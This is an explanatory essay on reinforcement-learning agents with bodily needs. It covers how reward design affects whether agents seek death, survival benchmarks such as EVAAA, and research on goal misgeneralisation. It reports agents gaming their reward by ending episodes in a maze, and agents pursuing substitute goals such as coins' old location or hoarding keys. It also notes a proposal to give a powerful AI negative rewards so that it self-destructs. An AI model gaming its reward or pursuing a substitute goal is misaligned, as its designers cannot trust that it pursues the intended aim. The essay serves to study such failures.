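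Keramati and Gutkin let the learner treat each combination of internal and external state as a separate situation. They warned that this makes learning with a table of values practically impossible, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. A creature with 20 energy levels, 20 water levels and 1,000 possible positions has 400,000 situations to learn about. Neural networks have since eased the problem by treating similar situations alike, and Yoshida and colleagues list homeostatic agents that learn from camera images and control many joints at once.

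The information an agent receives about its body can be quite crude. Laurencon and colleagues give their agents only the difference between each internal level and its set point, so an agent senses something like hunger without knowing how much energy it has or how much would be ideal.

An agent can also judge how well its last action worked by sensing its body, if it remembers the action. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested this on an agent with one need, energy, and three places to look for food. Only one place had food at a time, and at each step the food had a 1% chance of moving. An agent that sensed its energy but not its previous action did not survive long. When Yoshida added the previous action to the inputs of a network with a working memory, the agent soon reached the maximum lifetime of 2,000 steps, even though its weights stayed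 fixed during the tests. For example, a rise in energy after a visit to the second place indicated food there, so the agent could go back. An agent that received its last reward directly learned even faster.

Animals don't always act on their current needs either, because a well-practised habit tends to keep the strength it acquired in training even when the animal's needs have changed. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain roughly corrects for this by scaling the strength of every habit by the ratio of the new drive to the old. The correction is exact only if all the needs have grown or shrunk by the same proportion. If an animal trained while slightly hungry becomes very hungry, its food-seeking habits get stronger, as they should, but so do its water-seeking habits.

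### When an agent would rather be dead

None of this guarantees that an agent tries to stay alive. A simpler agent might receive −1 for every step it is alive, a penalty programmers often use to encourage speed, and nothing once it is dead. Ignoring discounting, another 100 steps of life are worth −100 and immediate death is worth 0, so the agent does better by dying. If the reward for each living step is raised by 2, the same 100 steps are worth +100, and the agent should try to stay alive.

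Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the agent can die, because the agent collects the constant only while it is alive. The constant normally makes no difference in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that the sign of an idealised agent's rewards can determine whether it avoids or seeks death. The agent knows exactly how its world works and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. The probabilities of what it will observe next may add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing. Dying is then equivalent to entering a state the agent can never leave, where every reward is 0. This makes death the worst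 possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, and some course of action has an expected reward above 0, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

They suggest that developers might use this by giving a powerful AI negative rewards, so that it destroys itself as soon as it is able to, before it can become a threat. They also admit that an AI looking for a way to die would itself be dangerous. The agents in their theorems need more computation than any computer could provide, and an ordinary trained policy may never discover that death is an option, or may discover it and fail to learn from it.

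The results are stranger for an agent that must learn about its world. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because it could only have observed the danger by dying. In the limit, it expects the course it is following to be perfectly safe, however dangerous it really is.

Keramati and Gutkin are more hopeful about learning to avoid danger without experiencing it. Their simulated agent started with its one internal variable 30 units from the set point and moved it up or down one unit at a time. In a million steps, the variable never went more than 40 units from the set point. Long runs in the wrong direction are unlikely by chance, and when the agent returns to a level it has visited, it has already learned that going further is punished. But this variable changed only when the agent moved it. In a body that runs down by itself, an agent that does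 nothing will eventually reach a dangerous level, so it has to find food before then.

### What the drive-reduction reward implies about death

Rewarding the creature with $-D$ at every step may seem a simpler way to minimise deviations than rewarding the fall in $D$, but the two produce the same behaviour only if the creature can't die. A reward of $-D$ is never positive, so Martin and colleagues' theorem implies that the creature can do better by dying. With $\gamma = 0.99$, living for ever with a mild, constant deviation of 2 is worth −200, while death is worth 0. The equations of Laurencon and colleagues avoid this problem by summing deviations to infinity. If the sum stopped at death, the shortest life would score best.

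Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the set point, so it leaves open what their own reward implies about dying somewhere else. The answer follows from the same algebra. Suppose the creature dies at step $T$, when its drive is $D_T$, and receives nothing afterwards. The sum then stops early and leaves one term without a partner:

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-1}D_k \;-\; \gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

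The last term equals what the creature would lose if it lived forever with its drive stuck at $D_T$. Under the drive-reduction reward, death is therefore as bad as living forever in the condition the creature died in.

This works well for death by starvation. If a creature dies when its energy reaches 0, 10 units from its set point, it has to pass through worse and worse states on the way, and its death is penalised as heavily as staying on the brink of starvation for ever. Almost any life is better. Yoshida's experiment with three feeding places used 100 times the squared deviation as the drive and ended the agent's life when its energy was 1 unit from the set point. An agent that starved from a good starting condition would lose 100 points, before discounting, while one that hovered near the set point would lose very little. Yoshida describes no separate penalty for dying, and the agent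 apparently didn't need one.

Sudden death, however, can score better than staying alive. Suppose the creature has eaten and drunk its fill, so its energy and water are both at 10, and it is at the edge of a cliff. If it jumps and the simulation simply ends, it dies with $D_T = 0$, which counts as perfect balance for ever. If it walks away, it will get hungry again and its total will fall below zero, so a creature that planned perfectly would jump. The same problem arises if a predator eats the creature when it is full.

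Designers can prevent this in several ways. They can make bodily damage an essential variable, as *EVAAA* does with its tissue integrity, so that a fall raises $D$ before it kills the agent. They can also subtract a fixed penalty at death or give a small reward for every step alive. For an agent with an average deviation of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, an endless life starting from the set points is worth −2. A reward of $w$ per step adds $100w$, so any $w$ above 0.02 makes living worth more than dying. Finally, they can replace the distance-based reward with one for survival itself. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) takes this approach, redefining the aim of Ashby's homeostat as maximising the probability of surviving many steps.

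When a simulated creature dies, the program usually gives it a new body with full gauges and continues. The programmer also has to make sure the code doesn't count this restart as an ordinary step. Otherwise, $D$ would drop from its worst value to its best, and dying would bring the largest reward in the game.

### Keeping options open

An agent can also acquire a reason to survive without any set points. Empowerment, on which Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument that persistence leads to care, has an exact definition in terms of an agent's next $n$ actions, $A_1$ to $A_n$, and the state $S_{t+n}$ that they lead to:

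$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions give about the resulting state. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. On an open grid, a creature that can step in four directions or stand still can reach five positions, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. On ice so slippery that it moves at random whatever it does, its empowerment is zero, even though it could end up anywhere.

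Using empowerment as the reward avoids the problem with signs, because empowerment is never negative and is zero after death. Martin and colleagues' agent preserves itself under these conditions. Even a well-fed creature at the edge of a cliff would have a reason not to fall, since death would end its reward.

Empowerment has weaknesses that set points don't. It covers only the next $n$ steps, so when $n$ is 10, a creature that will starve in 50 steps can score as well as a healthy one. The agent also needs a model of what its actions lead to, which a simple homeostatic agent can do without. Empowerment also has no level that counts as enough, so an agent that maximises it has a reason to hoard whatever might widen its options, whereas a homeostatic agent is penalised for eating past its set point.

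### Survival without any reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), at Harvard's Kempner Institute, used no reward function. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they filled a grid world with agents that each had a small neural network with random initial weights. In the largest runs, the world had over a million cells and the population exceeded 60,000. Every action uses energy and water. An agent that runs out of either quickly loses health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Even well-fed agents take slightly more damage as they age, so none live forever. An agent that has gathered enough energy, water and a third resource, biomass, can produce a child, which inherits its parent's weights with small random mutations. Policies change only through these mutations.

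On maps with both land and water, all the agents that started on dry land died of thirst within the first 5,000 steps. Those that started in the water ate the food around them and multiplied quickly. Once they had eaten most of it, a few stumbled ashore. In populations with a compass sense, their descendants evolved to travel far inland for food and return to the water to drink. This behaviour appeared less reliably in agents without a compass and in small worlds. According to John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, useful behaviours in small worlds could vanish through early bad luck or the spread of a harmful mutation, while larger populations had time to recover.

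These agents have no drive in the sense of a built-in reward, so the researchers don't have to decide whether death should score zero or less. Lines of agents that walk off to die leave no copies. But the researchers still set the rules for what an agent needs, what kills it and what it must use up to produce a child. Those rules favour leaving descendants, which is not quite the same as surviving. A policy that kept its agent in perfect health but never led it to reproduce would disappear after one lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin likewise acknowledge that animals' physiological stability is itself a means to reproduction, and that animals sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

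The agents sense their own age, health and stores, so evolution could produce agents that head for water only when their own supply is low. But individuals don't learn, because their networks have no memory and their weights stay fixed from birth to death. An agent born on unfamiliar ground therefore has only the responses that worked for its ancestors.

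## Do agents with bodily needs cope in worlds they were not trained in?

Unlike the evolved foragers, most agents with bodily needs learn during their lives, but once their developers freeze the weights, they enter unfamiliar worlds much as the foragers do, with no further training. The fullest test of this is *EVAAA*, the survival world in which Sungwoo Lee and colleagues trained agents in one set of surroundings and tested them in another. The best agents passed some of the tests some of the time, while people passed nearly all of them. We can't tell from those scores alone whether the agents failed because they had lost a motive or because they lacked a skill.

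### Four levels of training and seven tests

An agent in *EVAAA* can stand still, move forward, turn left, turn right or eat. At each step, its network receives four numbers for satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage, along with a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels. Ten numbers describe the smell of nearby resources, which gets stronger as the agent approaches them. Nine heat sensors sample the temperature around the agent, and ten on-off signals indicate obstacles in different directions.

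The agent's four internal variables drift over time and jump after events such as a meal. An episode ends when any of them leaves its permitted range. The reward is the fall in squared deviation from the set points, a version of the drive-reduction reward, and is the same in every world. An appendix also gives a second form of the reward, minus the distance from the set points.

Training starts in open fields with food and water. The second level adds bonfires, rocks and bushes, and puts resources near landmarks that the agent can learn. The third adds partial walls, and in its later stage food appears in only one randomly chosen region per episode. At the fourth level a predator patrols the area, switching between resting, searching, chasing and attacking, and nightfall changes the temperature, visibility and the predator's habits.

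Each of the seven test worlds isolates a particular ability. Two test the basic abilities of choosing between two resources according to need and avoiding collisions. The others test taking risks for a resource, finding the way in a Y-shaped maze, switching goals when the internal variables suddenly change, planning for several needs at once, and surviving predators through day and night. The agent has the same body, senses and actions as in training. The tests change the geometry, the dangers and the state of the body, but none specifically tests unfamiliar-looking food. They are therefore closer to a new layout than to a new world like the desert with yellow fruit. The agents train in the levels and are only evaluated in the test worlds, so the scores reflect what they learned beforehand.

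Lee and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and DreamerV3 learns a model of its world and practises on situations that model predicts. All three are older than the benchmark, and DQN dates from the mid-2010s. Eight people also went through the same training and tests.

DreamerV3 survived longest at every level of training. DQN was faster to learn the first stage, an open field, but neither DQN nor PPO could survive beyond it. All three did better on the complex levels if they trained on the easier ones first, but survival times still fell sharply after the stage with randomly placed food.

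DreamerV3 also did best of the three in the test worlds, but its results were erratic. Training at a harder level did not reliably improve them, even on the two basic tests. This is some evidence against the idea that harder training produces a more adaptable agent. One possible reason is that agents at hard levels keep dying too early to get much practice at anything. Another is that they learn tricks that work only at those levels.

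The eight people scored close to the maximum on all seven tests. They had a lifetime of practice at walking round obstacles, and although they did not feel the thirst shown on the gauge, understanding what the gauges meant was apparently enough. The difference between people and agents therefore seems to be more in skill than in motivation.

A newer benchmark, *ForagerSim* (2026), fits this reading. In its much larger outdoor worlds, the player has to follow a cue to a well whose location changes, then return home. A human player made this round trip three or more times. PPO and DreamerV3 could find the well but struggled to learn the way home. DreamerV3 wandered out of the main area into an endless forest in one world, and PPO did so in all of them. These failures aren't evidence about transfer, because they happened in the worlds the agents were trained in. But if current algorithms can't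 reliably learn to return home, they will probably do badly in unfamiliar mazes whatever drives they are given.

### Telling a lost motive from a missing skill

Suppose an agent starves in a new maze. An experimenter could put food right in front of it, once when it is hungry and once when it is full. If it eats only when hungry, hunger still drives it to eat, at least when the food is familiar, and its problem is finding the food. The experimenter could then move the food further away, or add a wall, until the agent fails again. If the agent instead ignores the food in front of it while its energy runs out, and it can still see and move normally, better navigation won't help.

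The goal-switching test in *EVAAA* works like the berry-and-pond test, except that the agent's bodily state changes while it is on its way. An agent that keeps heading for the food when its hydration suddenly drops might be following a habit, or it might have forgotten where the water was. The test is therefore fairest when both resources stay in view.

Some of the agents' behaviour gives better evidence than their scores. In the test with two resources, agents that had trained beyond the first stage sometimes chose wrongly at first, then took a detour to correct the mistake. This suggests that they had misjudged the choice but were still guided by their needs, because an agent that had only learned to walk to the nearest food would have had no reason to turn round.

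In the Y-maze, agents that had trained with randomly placed food sometimes ended their own lives. They had learned during training to reset the episode this way when they couldn't find food. This response carried over to the new surroundings, but it isn't one that a survival benchmark is meant to produce.

The agents lacked both the skill to find the food and a motive to stay alive at all costs. But the drive itself may be at fault, because a reward that is never positive, like the appendix's version, can favour an early death. In that case, the agents learned what they were rewarded for. The drive-reduction version gives them less reason to die early. One could test this by repeating the training with a penalty for death. If the agents then kept searching, the original reward was at fault.

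Yoshida's experiment with three feeding places gives a clearer example of a missing skill. The agent that could not sense its own last action died early. Energy falls by 0.05 per step and a successful meal adds 0.12, so an agent that starts at the set point starves after 20 steps without food. It also dies from overfeeding after 15 successful meals in a row. The food stays in one place for about 100 steps on average, so an agent that keeps visiting an empty place will usually starve before the food comes back.

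The agent that died young had the same reward function and the same energy reading as an agent that survived. It therefore failed because it lacked information, and we have no reason to think it had a different goal. The survivors showed a modest kind of transfer, since the food had also moved around during training and they faced only a new arrangement of a familiar problem.

Researchers can also study the network's internal activity. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) presents ForageWorld, where agents manage hunger, thirst, fatigue and health, and predators stay near the food. A program places the water sources, and the researchers log the network's activity at every step alongside the agent's actions and surroundings. Such records could be used to check whether a thirsty agent's network still represents the location of water the agent can no longer see. If it does and the agent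 walks away from the water, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason.

The reward in ForageWorld differs from drive reduction. The agent receives a positive reward only while its health, food, water and energy are all above half of their maximum. This encourages it to keep a reserve without filling every store to the top. However, the agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, so it has to give up its reward for a while before it can sleep. Someone who saw only that part of its behaviour might conclude that it had lost its motive, when it was accepting a short-term loss.

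### Adapting by continuing to learn

Earlier researchers often let learning continue after the surroundings changed. In experiments Di Paolo began publishing in 2000, simulated robots that moved towards light recovered after their visual field was inverted, because their neural connections kept changing. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that the needs in this kind of work were arbitrary values designers had labelled "homeostatic". They wanted a network whose own ability to function was at stake.

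Their network was a small image classifier that learned to recognise handwritten digits. It had no simulated body, and its vulnerable part was its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits 0 to 4 could lower the learning rate and digits 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network classified a digit and then either "ingested" it, which changed the learning rate by a tenth of its starting value, or rejected it. To decide, it simulated both options on the images it had seen recently and chose the one that led to more accurate answers.

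Man and colleagues then swapped the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9. They did this at different rates, up to 500 times in each pass through the data, or once every 100 images. At the highest rate, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic one kept improving. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network did slightly better. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, gave highly inconsistent results.

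This is valid evidence about adapting to change, but tests in which learning continues provide little evidence about whether a learned motive transfers. The network received the current labels throughout, so it was relearning the answers, and the images stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether vulnerability produced the benefit. The constant network kept the initial learning rate of 0.005 that all three networks shared, which may have been too low for a world that changed every 100 images. The homeostatic network raised its rate when changes were frequent and mostly failed to lower it when they became less frequent. A constant network with a higher rate might have done nearly as well, at least where changes stayed frequent. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates automatically.

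The published pseudocode raises a further doubt. Man and colleagues argue that a network that misidentifies a digit will mispredict the digit's effect on itself, which gives it a stake in being right. In the pseudocode, however, the network's own guess determines the effect. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8 and ingests it, its learning rate rises as predicted, although a 3 is supposed to lower it. A mistake changes which learning-rate change the network can choose, but never makes its prediction of that change wrong. A good control would be a network that ingests no digits, but tests a higher and a lower learning rate on recent images and keeps whichever works better. If it adapted equally well, the search for a good learning rate would explain the adaptation.

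### Whole-body movement from simple needs

Yoshida's studies of single agents with a simulated body are mostly about how much behaviour a few needs can produce, rather than how the agents cope in unfamiliar worlds. In Yoshida et al. (2021), the agent had to control its own movements continuously instead of picking from a short list such as "forward" and "eat". It received no reward for walking, but learned to move because it had to reach food to regulate its body. Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body motion as a side effect of this regulation. Yoshida's page *Verum factum* lists two further studies from 2024, one on integrated behaviour that emerges from homeostasis and another that applies the approach to robot behaviour.

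*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* extends the idea to Crafter, a survival game researchers use to test reinforcement learning. An agent trained only to keep its internal variables in balance learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. This is impressive because designers often add a separate reward for each skill. But the experiment leaves open whether the agent could use these skills elsewhere. If it stopped building shelters in another game, we would again need to find out whether it no longer valued shelter or didn't recognise the building materials.

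### Would an ordinary reward do as well?

To test whether a bodily drive itself helps, an experimenter would need two agents with the same body, network, senses and amount of training. Both should receive their gauge readings and die when a gauge leaves its range. One agent gets the drive-reduction reward, and the other gets an ordinary reward, such as a point for each piece of food. The experimenter then stops both agents from learning and moves them to a world where the food looks different. A third agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive would provide a stricter comparison, because its reward also favours survival and lacks only the set points.

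*EVAAA* varies the algorithm, the order of training and the senses, but always uses the same kind of reward. Agents failed completely if they lacked vision or if their inputs left out the internal variables, while losing smell mattered less than losing the heat or collision sensors. These results show that the agents use information about their bodies, but don't show that the bodily reward made them more adaptable than another reward would have. A comparison of rewards matters because AlphaGalileo presents the benchmark as one implementation of the group's wider framework, whose main promised benefit is greater autonomy and adaptability.

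Some researchers have run parts of this comparison. Laurencon and colleagues report that in the 2021 study with continuous movement, a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. This is a useful control, but the result is not very surprising, because a reward for each piece of food with no penalty for overeating gives the agent little reason to stop when it is full. The result also concerns how well the agent regulates its body, and an agent that does this worse could still be better at finding food in an unfamiliar place.

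In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid, either with the task reward alone or with an added reward based on three artificial needs. The needs were to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need grew over time, and the agent could relieve it by doing the matching activity. With the task reward alone, the agent learned to solve the task in 11 of 20 training runs. With the needs added, it did so in all 20.

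This advantage seems to have come from showing the agent which steps mattered, and a designer can do that without any needs. Picking up the key and opening the door are the two steps that lead to the goal, and the agent earned about 0.25 points the first time it did either. Metoyer therefore also trained agents whose needs never grew back after they were relieved. If recurring needs gave the agent a useful sense of urgency, these agents should have learned more slowly. They first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, against 312,000 for the agents whose needs returned, a difference well within chance.

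Metoyer also removed the two helpful needs, kept only the need to see new views, and compared these agents with agents given a standard exploration bonus, a reward that shrinks each time the agent sees the same view in an episode. Metoyer trained both kinds of agent on an 8-by-8 grid and tested them at intervals on new layouts, some on a 16-by-16 grid. On the larger grid, agents with the exploration bonus succeeded 58% of the time, averaged over all the tests during training. Agents with the need succeeded 33% of the time when it grew slowly and 1% when it grew four times as fast.

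This study is the closest anyone has come to the missing comparison. It tests agents with a recurring need against agents with an ordinary bonus in places they had not seen, and the agents with the need did worse. But the unfamiliar setting was a new, larger layout with the same keys and doors, and a need for new views is very different from hunger. The agents also could not die from unmet needs, so they lacked the pressure that Christov-Moore and colleagues expect to produce knowledge that transfers.

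## Does the agent learn the intended motive or a substitute for it?

Metoyer's experiment compared how well two kinds of reward train an agent. With either kind, the agent can learn to pursue something its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in mazes and simple video games, with agents that have no bodily needs, so applying their results to hunger and thirst is an extrapolation.

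### Why training cannot tell the motives apart

If all the food in the meadow is red and round, and nothing else is, a creature that seeks whatever raises its energy earns the same reward as one that approaches red round things whenever its energy is low. Training strengthens whichever motive the creature already has, so more training in the same meadow would not replace a substitute motive with the intended one. A more carefully written reward function would not help either, because the existing one is already correct.

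Because the drive penalises overeating, training discourages the crudest substitute, which is to eat red, round things regardless of the energy reading. But the creature could still learn to check its energy reading and then look for something red and round.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define exactly when a training world is useless for separating two goals. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $\theta$ if the goal is $R$, and let $\tilde{R}$ be a substitute goal. The world provides no evidence against the substitute if

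$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In some environments, every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the true goal. This is true of a meadow where berries are the only red round things, but not if the meadow also contains red pebbles, because a hungry creature could then score perfectly on the substitute while collecting pebbles.

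*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even a highly capable agent can go wrong in this way. Suppose an agent pursues the substitute well in every possible world. If the substitute and the true goal have the same best policies in all the training worlds, the agent also does as well as possible by the true goal there, so training may produce it. But in a world where everything that is best for the substitute is very bad for the true goal, the agent will fail at the true goal because it still pursues the substitute well. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often, which depends on which goals a network learns most easily.

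### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any reward. When they placed the coin randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

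The score alone may not show whether the agent learned to seek the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

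Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of their agent had learned different substitutes. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor chooses what to do. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor steered it through all 114 times and kept going right, away from the spot the critic rated most highly. So an agent may not have a single goal.

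They expect an agent to learn a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent collected keys and spent them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. A creature trained where food was scarce might similarly hoard food if its body allowed it to carry any.

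An agent can learn a substitute for the intended motive even when its training includes evidence against the substitute. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a grid world where an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no points, but a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and missed apples as a result, even though in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did experience a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

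Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether the agent achieves it after a little extra training. This test could help explain the starving agents in *EVAAA*. An agent that succeeded after a few practice episodes in the maze probably had the skill already, while one that needed nearly as much training as a beginner probably lacked it.

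A more mathematical test asks whether an agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for a path $\tau$. One is its probability if the policy is pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over all the candidates:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function. The other is the path's probability if the policy is a "device" that maps positions to movements without any goal. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and a survival game has far too many possible goals to list.

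### Predicting the substitute from the training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the order of an agent's training to predict which goals it would pursue. Their agents saw colour images of 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended after at most 200 steps. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which was always red or black. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

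In the tests, each maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They then gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that chess players know. An agent should choose object A over object B with probability

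$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two scores. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving aside near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had not taught them how to choose between unfamiliar objects. This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others. Predicting them from its training alone is a separate problem.

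Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Both had learned to reach a red object of a particular shape, and their rewards don't explain why one preferred the shape and the other the colour.

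Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and produced a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross learned to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably. The researchers found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

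Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each of the four colours and six shapes. The value $v$ of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the probability that the agent reaches object $a$ rather than object $b$ or neither is

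$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

The method simulates training by changing the ten numbers in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term that discourages complete certainty stops the process when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant fitted to the data. If we ignore any spillover from one feature to another, each feature $i$ of the goal gains

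$$\Delta v_i = \Big(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_{\text{goal}}\Big)\,\frac{s_i}{s_{\text{colour}} + s_{\text{shape}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's salience, or how quickly the network learns to value it. The fitted value of $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a target of 1.43. The fitted saliences are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Starting from zero, the formula gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
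|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.81 when it first encounters the red cross. Only 0.63 of the target remains to be learned, and a third of that goes to red, so crosses end up with less than half the value they have in the first row. The diamond keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking", and the method closely resembles a standard model of it.

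To test the method, the researchers trained another 190 agents, some of which had a second, unrewarded object in their training mazes. The full version allows for spillover and has 57 parameters, shared across all 298 agents. It correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.03%. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.28%, so an agent's history matters. A version given both goals but not their order scored 87.10%, so the order had only a small effect overall.

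These percentages come from the same data the researchers used to fit the parameters, but the method also worked on new cases. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its average error on agents with two stages was 0.19, against 0.38 for random guessing. (The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones.)

All of these results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm in small mazes, with one training run for each agent. The preference for shapes may not hold elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. A designer would therefore have to test their particular network to find out whether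 a creature generalises from berries to other round things or to other red things.

### Choosing worlds that expose the substitute

Varying the training worlds so that the substitute sometimes fails can help, but a small share of such worlds isn't always enough. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But suppose 1% of the creature's training worlds contain only yellow fruit, and scores range from 0 to 1. A creature that ignores yellow fruit loses at most 0.01 on average, so an imperfect training process could easily fail to correct it.

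Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for the worlds where an agent falls furthest short. They measure the shortfall by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a world and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training aims to minimise an agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An automatic "adversary" selects training worlds where regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent ignores yellow fruit, its regret is high in worlds where yellow fruit is the only food, so the adversary selects more of them. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum will also score within that margin of the best in any mixture of the available worlds.

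One test of regret-based training used a simulated mouse in a maze. In the first task, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. With ordinary training, this substitution persisted until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods prevented it when the share was 1%, and some worked with even less. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training prevented the substitution once about 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the dish. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the methods. In the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the substitution than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

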